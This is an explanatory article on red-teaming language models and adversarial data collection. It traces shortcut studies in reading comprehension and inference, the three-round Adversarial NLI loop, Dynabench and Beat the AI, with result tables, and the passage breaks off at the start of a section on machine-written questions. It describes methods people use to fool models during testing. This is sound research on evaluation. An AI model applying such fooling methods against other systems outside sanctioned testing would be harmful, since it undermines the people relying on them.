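# Red-teaming language models: adversarial data collection by people, and the uneven coverage of attack datasets

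## What red-teaming a language model means and where it came from

Red-teaming a language model means deliberately trying to make it fail. People write inputs meant to draw out wrong or harmful replies, or use a program to write them, and the developers study the results. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes using red-teaming to "discover, measure, and attempt to reduce" harmful outputs.

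A collection of attacks that suits one of these uses may not suit another. For finding failures, one striking example is enough, even if it is rare. Measuring how often a model fails requires a fixed set of inputs, a rule for what counts as a failure, and some idea of what the inputs represent. Training requires many examples, each with a label or reply that somebody can vouch for. If a hundred people look for a model's weak spots and all find the same one, the developers have discovered a problem and can train on it, but they can't infer much from the share of successful attempts about how often the model will fail for other people.

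According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s for the side that played the Soviet Union in its modelling, and computer security later adopted it. Companies that began testing chat models for harmful replies took the term from security, though their methods drew a good deal on older adversarial testing in language processing. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", a definition that Feffer and colleagues found "strikingly vague" about which flaws to look for and who should look. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it no longer gives the definition legal force. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the same wording in its glossary entry for *artificial intelligence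 red-teaming*, taken from one of its own guidance documents.

### Three tasks with right answers

The older work dealt mostly with tasks where, unlike in open conversation, a reply is simply correct or incorrect.

In span-based question answering, the model reads a passage and picks out the stretch of text that answers a question. For example, given a passage about precipitation falling under gravity and the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", the model should pick out "gravity". This example comes from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*; Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), for which crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) wrote more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

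In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies how they are related. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if it might be true. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because the premise doesn't say why the dogs are running.

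Hate-speech classification is the task of deciding whether a text attacks people for belonging to a group. "People from that country are vermin" is hateful, but "Nobody should call people from that country vermin" is not, even though it contains nearly all the same words. A model that labels text hateful whenever it contains "vermin" will get the second sentence wrong.

### Exact match and F1

Two scores are standard for span answers, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer. Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit and equals 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the model's answer, and recall R is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the reference.

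Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model answers "monsoon trough". Without the article, the reference has four words and the answer has two, both of which appear in the reference. So P = 2/2 = 1, R = 2/4 = 0.5, and F1 = (2 × 1 × 0.5) / 1.5, or about 0.67. The exact match score is zero. Rajpurkar and colleagues give this pair as typical of how human answers differ, and such differences mostly explain why people scored 77.0% on exact match but 86.8% on F1. When a question has several reference answers, the best match counts, and the final score is the average over all questions. Researchers still use these formulas. For example, *BOS Summary* (2026) applies them to a dataset of questions asked in dialogue.

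Classification needs a different metric, because one class is often much larger than the other. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a small class counts as much as a large one. If 10 of 100 posts are hateful and a classifier labels every post harmless, its accuracy is 90%. Its F1 is about 0.95 on the harmless class and zero on the hateful class, so its macro F1 is about 0.47.

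### Good scores from superficial cues

By 2017 the best system on the Stanford questions had reached an F1 of 84.7%, against 91.2% for people. Jia and Liang doubted that these systems understood what they read. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), they tested the systems by adding one sentence to the end of each passage. A program changed the names, numbers and adjectives in the question and combined the altered question with a fake answer of the right type to make a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar. One passage included the fact that John Elway had played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. After Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a leading model changed its answer from Elway to Dean.

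Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. People's scores also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but part of that drop came from ordinary slips rather than confusing passages, because the procedure tried up to five candidate sentences and kept whichever lowered the score most. With one sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2% and the best model scored 56.0%. These models were largely matching words in the question to words in the passage.

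In natural language inference, the weakness lay partly in the data. Crowdworkers had received a premise and written one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It found the right label for 67.0% of the test examples in SNLI, the best-known dataset of this kind, even though the task should be close to impossible without the premise. Always guessing the most common label would give 34.3%. On the more varied MultiNLI, the classifier scored about 53%.

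This happens because people writing quickly for pay fall back on habits. To contradict a premise, many workers used "no", "nobody" or "never". To write something neutral, they added a purpose or a cause, which also made neutral sentences longer. For entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". They may have learned some of this from the instructions, since the dogs in the field were the worked example in the SNLI guidelines, which included "animals", "outdoors" and a stick to catch.

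Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right (the easy part) and examples it got wrong (the hard part). The strongest of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The gap is large, though the hard part probably also contains more examples that are difficult for other reasons. A score of 72.7% is far above chance, so the models had learned some inference, but less than the overall score of 86.5% suggested.

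Another cue involves both sentences. When every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the label is usually entailment. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, and a model that only checks for shared words cannot tell the two apart. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training examples in MultiNLI that fit the shared-words rule and 261 that break it. They generated thousands of sentence pairs from templates, half built so that the rule, or a narrower version of it, gives the wrong label. Four models that did well on the ordinary test set mostly scored under 10% on those misleading pairs, where random guessing would score 50%. BERT, then among the strongest language models, scored 0% when the subject and object were swapped.

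Template sentences are stilted and rarely resemble real text. Still, a score near zero is more informative than one near chance, because it shows that the models were consistently applying the wrong rule rather than guessing. McCoy and colleagues also found that adding examples of the same type to the training data reduced the problem, and researchers have collected most adversarial data since then in the hope of a similar effect.

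All of these models are small and old by present standards, but the cues persist. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can also guess labels from the hypothesis alone when language models write the sentences instead of crowdworkers. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest signs of contradiction in SNLI, much the same list as eight years earlier.

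### From hard test questions to builders and breakers

One way to keep models from passing a test by shortcuts is to use a model in making it. Zweig and Burges (2012), in *A Challenge Set for Advancing Language Modeling*, did this with sentences from Sherlock Holmes novels, each missing one word. An n-gram model, which predicts a word from the few words next to it, generated 150 replacements for the missing word. If the original word scored better than all of them, the researchers dropped the sentence. Human judges then picked, from the 30 best replacements, four that were grammatical but made no sense in the sentence as a whole. This produced 1,040 questions with five choices each. The model that had supplied the wrong answers got 31% right, compared with 20% for guessing, and a person who tried 100 of the questions got 91 right.

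A year later, Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013), in *MCTest*, paid crowdworkers to write children's stories with four multiple-choice questions each. At least two of the four had to depend on more than one sentence of the story, so that word matching alone would not be enough to answer them. The crowdworkers did not write against a model, but Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, credit *MCTest* with suggesting this as a future step.

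The 2017 contest "Build It Break It, The Language Edition" came closer to that. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes the contest, which borrowed its format from an earlier one, Build It Break It Fix It. Teams of "builders" submitted systems, most of which classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Teams of "breakers" looked at the systems' output on sample data and wrote minimal pairs, each consisting of a sentence from a real review and a slightly changed version of it. For example, "I love this movie!" might become "I'm mad for this movie!", which is still positive but contains a word that often signals anger.

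A pair of sentences broke a system only if the system got one right and the other wrong. A split result suggests that the change between the sentences caused the error, whereas a system that fails on both may just be weak. To score a team, the organisers multiplied each system's accuracy on ordinary data by the share of the team's pairs that broke it, then averaged over the systems. A team whose pairs broke an 80%-accurate system 40% of the time would score 0.32 on it, and less for the same break rate on a less accurate system.

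Between 24% and 29% of the pairs broke each of the six sentiment systems. The two teams that used linguistic knowledge to make their changes scored 31.17 and 28.66 (out of 100), and the two that relied mainly on neural networks to produce sentences scored 19.28 and 7.48. Four teams are too few to settle whether people are better breakers than programs. The organisers also found some of the breakers' labels questionable, which means a system could be counted as fooled when it was right. They recommended that outsiders check disputed labels.

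### Perturbing, filtering, and writing against a live model

Researchers now have three main ways to get examples that a model finds hard, and the differences affect what the examples are good for.

Automatic perturbation uses a program to change existing text. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts the methods by whether they alter characters (swapped letters, extra spaces), words (synonyms), or whole sentences, as in the Super Bowl example. A program can make thousands of such changes, but only of the types its designers thought of, and an unrestricted search tends to produce gibberish. When Jia and Liang let one program add any sequence of words, average F1 on four models dropped to 6.7%, but the additions were text that no person would write.

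To filter a finished dataset, researchers run a model over it and throw out the examples the model gets right. This takes little effort, but Gururangan and colleagues warned that it can replace one cue with another. If a filter removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailing sentences and becomes a sign of those. A similar problem had already appeared in the Sherlock Holmes questions. The wrong answers had been selected for their high ratings from the n-gram model, so the right answer tended to have a low rating on one part of the score. Zweig and Burges found that they could raise accuracy to 43% by exploiting this, with no better grasp of the sentences.

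The remaining method is adversarial data collection, in which people write examples to fool a live model, called the target model, and earn a reward when it gets one wrong. Standard data collection is the same work without a model. The writer sees the model's answer at once, guesses what misled it, and tries again. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, compare such a writer to a "white hat" hacker. The breakers of 2017 had only saved predictions to work from, and their pairs were used for testing, not retraining. With a live model, people can follow up weaknesses nobody had listed beforehand, and they write sentences that other people can read and check. But they also fit their examples to that model, so the examples may not fool a different one.

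## The adversarial collection loop, shown in natural language inference

Nie and colleagues built Adversarial NLI (ANLI) in three rounds. After each round they retrained the target model on the new examples, so the writers in round two faced a model already trained on the sentences that had fooled its predecessor. Repeating the loop like this is usually called dynamic adversarial data collection. The idea is that if a model relies on a shortcut, people will notice and exploit it, their examples will go into the training data, and the shortcut will stop working.

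### One round, step by step

Each writer, a crowdworker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, received a target label and a passage of several sentences, called the "context", which served as the premise. The writer had to produce a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would label differently. To avoid technical terms, the instructions asked for statements that were "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither, given the passage.

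After each submission, the writer saw the probability that the model assigned to each label, which helps to show how close the attempt came to fooling the model. If the model chose the right label, the writer tried again with the same passage and label, up to five times in round one and ten times in later rounds. Once the model got a hypothesis wrong, the writer noted why they thought the model had failed.

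Other workers then checked the writer's label. If two verifiers agreed with the writer, the example counted as a verified error. If only one did, a third verifier broke the tie. If two verifiers agreed on a different label, their label replaced the writer's, and if nobody agreed, the researchers threw the example out.

The researchers then split the data. The development set (used for tuning) and the test set contain only verified errors, with equal numbers of each of the three labels. The training set contains the remaining verified errors, the relabelled examples, and all the hypotheses that the model had labelled correctly, which nobody checked. The researchers trained a new model on this set and older data, then repeated the process with new passages.

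One published example from round two began with a passage defining a melee weapon as one for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The target label was "contradiction". The writer submitted "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model labelled it "entailment", perhaps because nearly all the important words also appear in the passage. The writer explained in a note that melee weapons are good for hand-to-hand combat "but NOT ranged". One verifier chose contradiction and another chose neutral, which is defensible because the passage never says that melee weapons are bad at a distance. The third verifier chose contradiction, and the example went into the development set.

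### What the safeguards prevent

As in the 2017 contest between builders and breakers, some of the apparent errors came from doubtful labels. In round one, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.68% of submissions (the unverified error rate), but disagreements where other people confirmed the writer's label made up only 18.33% of submissions (the verified error rate). In rounds two and three, about half of the apparent errors were not confirmed. The share of submissions with an unconfirmed error changed little, from 11% in round one to about 9% later, while the share with a confirmed error halved. So as the model improves, more of its apparent errors are slips by the writer or disputable labels, and a strong model's unverified error rate may measure the writers as much as the model.

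The researchers paid writers a standard rate. They also paid a bonus, but only when the model was wrong and other people had confirmed the label, so writers could not earn it with a false label. The rates went up as the rounds got harder.

From round two on, the target was an ensemble of models with the same design and training data but different random starting points. A program picked one at random for each turn. Otherwise, a writer who found a quirk in one model could have exploited it repeatedly, filling the dataset with examples of little wider interest.

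As a last safeguard, Nie and colleagues reserved some writers for the test set, because a model can learn how a particular person phrases contradictions and then score well on that person's test examples without doing much inference. They call the resulting difference in scores negligible, which seems to understate it a little. With no ANLI examples in its training data, the language model RoBERTa scored 32.8% on the whole test set and 33.7% on the reserved writers' part. After training on all three rounds, it scored 53.7% and 49.7%. The gap appeared only after the model trained on the regular writers' examples, so it probably picked up some of their habits, though this accounts for a small part of the gain.

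### The three rounds

The first target was BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. For round two, the researchers switched to RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same family. They added the round-one examples to the training data, along with a converted version of FEVER, a dataset of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia. For round three, they added the round-two examples and also brought in passages from news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to guides.

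| Round | Target model | Training examples | Unverified error rate | Verified error rate | Mean tries per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One BERT model | 16,946 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa ensemble | 45,460 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 6.4 |
| 3 | Stronger RoBERTa ensemble | 100,459 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 6.4 |
| 3, Wikipedia passages only | Same as round 3 | 19,920 | 14.79% | 6.92% | 7.4 |
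| All | | 162,865 | 18.54% | 9.52% | 5.7 |

The verified error rate more than halved after round one, but the collection loop may not explain the whole drop, because RoBERTa also replaced BERT at that point. Rounds two and three allow a cleaner comparison on Wikipedia passages alone, where the rate fell from 8.07% to 6.92% and the mean number of tries rose from 6.4 to 7.4. The model became slightly harder to fool, but people with no special training still found a verified error about once in every fourteen submissions.

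The writers' tactics also changed. Nie and colleagues had 500 development examples from each round annotated by type of reasoning. Numbers and dates were involved in 38% of the round-one examples and less than half that share by round three, while inferences from word meanings roughly doubled. Part of this shift must come from the passages, since Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates.

Most training examples in Adversarial NLI did not fool the model they were written against. The error rates imply about 16,000 verified errors in total, of which 6,400 went into the development and test sets, leaving roughly 10,000 among the 162,865 training examples. When Nie and colleagues compared training on equal numbers of verified errors and unverified examples, the verified errors were far more useful. In the later rounds, a model trained only on the unverified examples performed at chance.

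### Why the first target scores zero

The researchers then measured how accuracy changed as they added each round to the training data. Chance accuracy on the ANLI test sets is 33%. The MultiNLI column gives accuracy on the part of the MultiNLI development set that covers the same genres as its training set.

| Model and training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | SNLI | MultiNLI |
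|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI, MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
| plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 90.9 | 86.3 |
| plus rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| RoBERTa: SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| plus round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| plus rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 92.9 | 91.0 |
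| plus rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |

The zero in the first row follows from how the researchers built the test set. They included an example in the round-one test only if this same BERT model had already got it wrong, so the model fails every example when tested again. Its 86.7% on MultiNLI suggests that it had learned some inference. A general problem with choosing test items by failure is that any single target model would score zero, however good it was.

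In rounds two and three, the target was a randomly chosen member of an ensemble, so a model could get right some of the examples that had fooled the others. The target models still scored only 19.3% and 20.4% on their own rounds, well below chance. Writers had evidently found weaknesses that all the RoBERTa models shared. But those weaknesses were partly specific to RoBERTa. BERT is weaker on every ordinary test, yet when trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, it beat RoBERTa on rounds two and three.

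BERT is also the better guide to whether training on one round prepares a model for the next, since nobody selected the later examples to fool it. Training on round one raised its round-two score from 28.9% to 32.6%, and adding round two raised its round-three score from 29.3% to 33.4%. Both gains were about four points and brought BERT only to chance. Scores improved greatly only when the training data included examples from the same round as the test. Three rounds is few, though, and a later study of the same task ran twenty.

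Performance on the older datasets changed little. Over the three rounds, BERT lost 0.4 points on SNLI and 1.1 on MultiNLI, while RoBERTa stayed level. RoBERTa's 92.9% on SNLI was a record at the time. SNLI and MultiNLI examples remained in the training mix throughout, which presumably helped. The gains on ANLI did not come only from having more data. When the researchers replaced part of the SNLI and MultiNLI data with ANLI examples and kept the total the same, RoBERTa's score on the round-one development set rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, and its scores on the older tests hardly changed.

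### Old cues removed, new ones left

A main aim of the loop was to get rid of hypotheses whose label can be guessed without the premise. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI and MultiNLI hypotheses alone, and it scored 71.8% on SNLI but between 29% and 33% on the three ANLI rounds, no better than chance with three labels. A hypothesis-only model trained on all the data, including ANLI, scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on those rounds, so ANLI hypotheses also contain cues to their labels, though weaker ones.

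With the passage available, RoBERTa scored 48.9% on round two and 44.4% on round three, only about two points more than without it. Nie and colleagues considered two explanations, extremely hard test examples and poor training data. They found evidence against the second when a RoBERTa model trained on ANLI alone scored 86% on MultiNLI, the same as BERT trained on nearly six times as many examples from SNLI and MultiNLI itself. This is good evidence that models can learn inference from the ANLI training examples, but it doesn't show that RoBERTa used inference on the ANLI test. Much of its above-chance accuracy there may have come from the new cues.

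### Dynabench and what became of it

Facebook's AI researchers, working with several universities, turned the loop into a public website called Dynabench, which opened in September 2020. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes four initial tasks: language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection. Anyone with a web browser could write an example, get the model's answer almost at once and see which words had most influenced it. One launch example, which people read as praise but a model might not, was a restaurant review that said the tacos were "to die for" and that it "stinks" not to be able to return soon.

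The site opened a fourth round of ANLI for inference. Its target combined two models with different architectures to make the examples less specific to one type. Writers explained separately why their label was right and why the model might fail. Kiela and colleagues give a verified error rate of 33.24% for all four rounds. This is hard to reconcile with the 9.52% that Nie and colleagues report, because the first three rounds supplied all but about 1,000 of the 170,294 examples. The two teams must have counted differently, so the higher figure is not evidence that models had become easier to fool.

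Kiela and colleagues saw several drawbacks to this approach. Examples written to trick a model may not resemble ordinary language. Writers may concentrate on the latest model's weak spot, while later models may lose abilities gained from earlier rounds. Their remedy was to mix adversarial with ordinary data and to keep testing on every old round. An ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and verify, compared with roughly $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, and they expected the cost to rise as models improved. They also limited the site to tasks where it is easy to decide whether an answer is wrong. For free text, they suggested asking the writer whether the reply was good enough.

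A benchmark that keeps changing also makes it harder to compare this year's model with last year's. Kiela and colleagues thought researchers would cope, as they already do with machine-translation contests that use new test sets every year. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, cautions that comparisons over time suffer unless the organisers keep the same item-writing rules, difficulty calibration and anchor items.

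Facebook AI (2021) reported that by September 2021 Dynabench had produced eight papers, four large open datasets and 400,000 raw examples. Facebook later handed it over to MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for hardware benchmarks. By MLCommons' count, the platform had more than 1,800 registered users at the time. It then increasingly hosted other people's contests. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, which took all its entries through Dynabench but involved no adversarial writing. MLCommons eventually merged Dynabench with DataPerf, a project on data quality. The combined working group's page, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, presents Dynabench as the group's platform and lists finding a "sustainable funding model" among its objectives.

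### Current models on ANLI

Nie and colleagues hoped to replace a fixed benchmark, which would eventually saturate, with a "moving post". *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), Meta AI's launch announcement, made the stronger claim that "the process cannot saturate". Such confidence was understandable in 2020, since GPT-3, then the most impressive language model available, did barely better than chance on ANLI when given only a few examples in its prompt.

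Models have improved a great deal since. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight large language models on the three original rounds without training them on ANLI. Averaged over the rounds, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 57.7% with reasoning off, GPT-4o 71.4% and Qwen3.8-27B 75.2%. Grok 4.7, which always reasons before it answers, scored 77.9% on a subset of the items. The 2020 RoBERTa model, which was trained on ANLI, scored 56.1% in the same experiment. The eight models don't include the newest from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the best score attainable today may well be higher.

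The remaining gap to 100% is partly due to disputable labels. In the original collection, individual verifiers agreed with the writer's label only 84% to 86% of the time. At least one label is also out of date. A round-two hypothesis states that the film *Toolbox Murders* is "both 41 years old and 15 years old". The label is "entailment", because one film of that name came out in 1978 and another in 2004, and the writer was working in 2019. A model that correctly calculates the films' ages in 2026 will get this item wrong. All eight models scored above 93% on 368 new sentence pairs that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had people check, dropping every disputed item. Those pairs were easier in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

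ANLI still seems to offer fewer shortcuts than older tests. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the nouns from the test items and measured how much of its margin above chance each system kept. Without nouns, a person often could not say what follows from what, so a high score on such text suggests that the system relies on shortcuts. RoBERTa fell from 87.8% to 72.8% on MultiNLI, where chance is 33.3%, so it kept 39.5 of 54.5 points, or 72%. Systems that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 72% of their margin on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Memorisation of test items is a less likely explanation for the difference. In the public training data of one model family, the researchers found the passages behind more than 70% of the items in rounds one and two, but very few of the hypotheses, and items whose passages were in that data held up no better than the rest.

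### Can a moving benchmark saturate?

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to its apparent ceiling and their scores are too similar to tell apart. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and the fifth-best score divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. It approaches 1 as the top scores converge. Of 60 benchmarks, including ANLI, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which the researchers count as high saturation.

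They recommend adversarial collection and regular updates to make a benchmark last, citing Dynabench as an example. Their own results show that updates don't guarantee this. LiveBench, whose organisers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99, with its five best models only 1.09 points apart at around 79%. The formula exaggerates the problem because it treats LiveBench's 1,000 questions as about 32, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. With the full 1,000, the index would be about 0.7, still on the edge of the high range. But LiveBench only replaces its questions, whereas the ANLI loop also selects new ones that are difficult for the current best model, so LiveBench's result doesn't refute the claim about Dynabench.

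The harder problem for that claim is that the benchmark has mostly stayed the same. Researchers in 2026 test on the same three rounds as in 2020, and scores on them have climbed as they do on any fixed test. A new round against a current model would probably find new errors, but we can use the old rounds to estimate the work involved. Suppose only one submission in a hundred were a verified error, and writers kept submitting unconfirmed errors at the rate of rounds two and three. Each usable test item would then require about a hundred hypotheses, and the verifiers would have to reject nine false alarms to find it.

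## Question answering and the effect of a stronger target model

In Adversarial NLI, the target model and its training data changed together between rounds, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a stronger target. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) separated the two for question answering by collecting three datasets with the same procedure and varying only the model that people had to fool: BiDAF, which predates large pretrained language models, then BERT, then RoBERTa. All three models were trained on the same SQuAD questions.

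### One procedure, three targets

A crowdworker saw a Wikipedia passage from SQuAD, typed a question and highlighted the answer. The target model then answered the same question, and a program compared the two answers by word-overlap F1. If the score was above 40%, the model won and the worker had to try again. This threshold allows for small differences between the answers. If the worker highlights "New York" and the model answers "New York City", F1 is 80%, so the model wins.

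The dataset includes only questions the model answered incorrectly, whereas Nie and colleagues had also kept the examples their model got right. It has 12,000 questions for each target model, split into 10,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The whole project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents per question.

| Target model | Target's F1 on SQuAD | Attempts people won | Questions others could answer | Human exact match | Human F1 |
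|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5% | 59.4% | 88.0% | 62.6% | 78.5% |
| BERT | 90.3% | 47.1% | 85.4% | 63.9% | 76.9% |
| RoBERTa | 93.6% | 44.0% | 82.6% | 58.7% | 73.7% |

Stronger models were only slightly harder to fool. RoBERTa outperformed people on ordinary SQuAD questions, but people trying to fool it still succeeded 44% of the time.

Three other workers answered each validation and test question, and the researchers dropped the question if none of them matched the writer's answer. More questions failed this check as the target got stronger. The researchers did not check the training questions this way and read only a sample of each worker's output, so perhaps one in eight to one in six training questions has an answer that other people would not give. The human scores in the table also fell as the target got stronger, so some of a model's low score on the RoBERTa questions comes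 from questions that are hard for anyone.

### How the questions changed

The longest run of words that a question shares with its passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD, 2.2 in the BiDAF set and 2.0 in the RoBERTa set. The interface included an instruction to avoid words from the passage, so workers did not have to discover this tactic themselves.

Bartolo and colleagues also sorted 100 questions from each set by the reasoning they require. In SQuAD, the passage stated 57% of the answers almost word for word. The figure was only 8% in the BiDAF set, so most of the drop came with the weakest target. Paraphrase became more common. For example, a passage that mentions "Seamans' establishment of an ad-hoc committee" led to the question "Who created the ad-hoc committee?"

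Questions that need several steps or outside knowledge became more frequent as the target model improved. "Into what family did the artist who represented the Art Deco style marry?" requires the reader to identify the artist in one sentence and find her husband in another. "Which musician was featured in the film Stormy Monday?" comes with a passage that lists four cast members, and the reader has to know already that Sting is the musician.

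One difficult type of question, however, became less common with the stronger target models. Comparisons, such as "Who was elected earlier, Robert Watson or Bert Bolin?", made up 11% of the BiDAF questions but only 1% of the BERT questions and 3% of the RoBERTa questions. BiDAF was probably worse at comparisons, and workers took advantage of this. The target's weaknesses therefore affect which kinds of question a dataset contains.

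### The same model with a new random seed

Training a neural network involves chance, because a random seed sets some of the initial values and the order of the examples. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each target model ten times on the same data with different seeds, then tested the retrained models on the questions that the original had answered incorrectly.

The original models scored 0.0% exact match because the dataset kept only questions they had failed. On the validation questions, retrained copies of BERT averaged 19.7% exact match, RoBERTa 15.7% and BiDAF 10.7%. Results on the test questions were similar, with BERT's F1 rising from 5.3% to 29.4%, compared with 76.9% for people. Retraining BERT without new data thus closed about a third of its gap with people.

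Many of the errors people find when they attack a single model arise by chance in that model's training run. Any benefit from training on adversarial questions therefore has to be measured from the retrained model's score, because measuring from zero would credit the new data with an improvement that retraining produces without it. Bartolo and colleagues suggested using several models as the target, as Nie and colleagues had done from their second round.

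### Training on questions written against weak and strong targets

The researchers then trained models on each dataset and tested them on all the others. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores. The first four rows use 10,000 training questions each, and the rest include the full SQuAD training set of 87,599 questions.

| RoBERTa's training data | SQuAD test | BiDAF questions | BERT questions | RoBERTa questions |
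|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, 10,000 questions | 82.8% | 53.8% | 34.0% | 22.1% |
| BiDAF questions | 80.0% | 64.3% | 51.5% | 39.9% |
| BERT questions | 75.1% | 60.7% | 49.8% | 38.8% |
| RoBERTa questions | 72.1% | 57.1% | 49.5% | 41.0% |
| Full SQuAD | 86.3% | 64.3% | 43.5% | 26.7% |
| Full SQuAD and BiDAF questions | 86.7% | 69.7% | 57.3% | 42.4% |
| Full SQuAD and BERT questions | 86.7% | 70.1% | 59.0% | 43.7% |
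| Full SQuAD and RoBERTa questions | 86.5% | 70.6% | 59.5% | 45.9% |
| All four | 86.9% | 74.1% | 65.1% | 52.7% |

Training on questions written against BiDAF raised RoBERTa's score on the RoBERTa questions to 39.9%. Training on questions written against RoBERTa itself raised it to 41.0%, a difference within the variation between random seeds. Adversarial data can therefore stay useful for training after the target model is obsolete, which matters when each dataset costs thousands of dollars. It loses its value as a test sooner. After training on all the data combined, RoBERTa reached 74.1% on the BiDAF questions, close to the human score of 78.5%.

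RoBERTa's score on ordinary questions, shown in the SQuAD column, was 82.8% when it was trained on 10,000 ordinary questions. The score fell to 80.0%, 75.1% and 72.1% as the training questions came from stronger targets. Bartolo and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the questions becoming less like SQuAD, though they also consider that RoBERTa may be too weak to learn well from questions designed to beat it. The rising share of questions that other people could not answer may also have contributed.

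Adding the full SQuAD training set removed the loss. It also made the RoBERTa questions the most useful of the three adversarial sets, though they had mostly been the least useful before. Ordinary questions outnumbered adversarial ones by nearly nine to one in these mixtures, so the result supports adding a modest amount of adversarial data to a large ordinary dataset but is weaker evidence about replacing one with the other. Kaushik and colleagues later tested such replacement in a randomized study, including its effect on questions from other sources.

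BiDAF could not learn from any of the adversarial questions. After training on questions it had answered incorrectly, it scored 11.6% on new questions of the same kind and 20.9% on SQuAD, compared with 54.3% on SQuAD after training on 10,000 ordinary questions. A model has to be good enough to learn whatever pattern the harder questions share.

### Is the test harder for the target than for other models?

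Even when trained on all four datasets, each model did worse than the other on questions written against it. BERT scored 54.2% on the RoBERTa questions to RoBERTa's 52.7%, and RoBERTa scored 65.1% on the BERT questions to BERT's 62.2%. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, looked for this effect across a wider range of models trained on SQuAD. Questions written against a stronger target were generally harder for all of them, so most of the difficulty was not specific to the target. There were also signs that the target was at an extra disadvantage, but Phang and colleagues did not consider this settled because the evidence came only from BERT and RoBERTa.

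Having people write against many more targets would have cost too much, so they also filtered four existing datasets with each of 18 models, removing the examples that were easy for that model. A model almost always ranked lower on data filtered with the same pretrained model. Stronger filtering models also left more examples whose labels people disagreed about. Filtering examples is different from writing them, but the result supports their advice to test a range of models and never to judge a dataset's difficulty by the model it was written against.

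### Machine-written adversarial questions

Writing such questions takes people time and money, so an obvious next step was to have a program imitate the writers. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, used a four-step pipeline to produce several hundred thousand more questions from the 30,000 adversarial training questions in *Beat the AI*.

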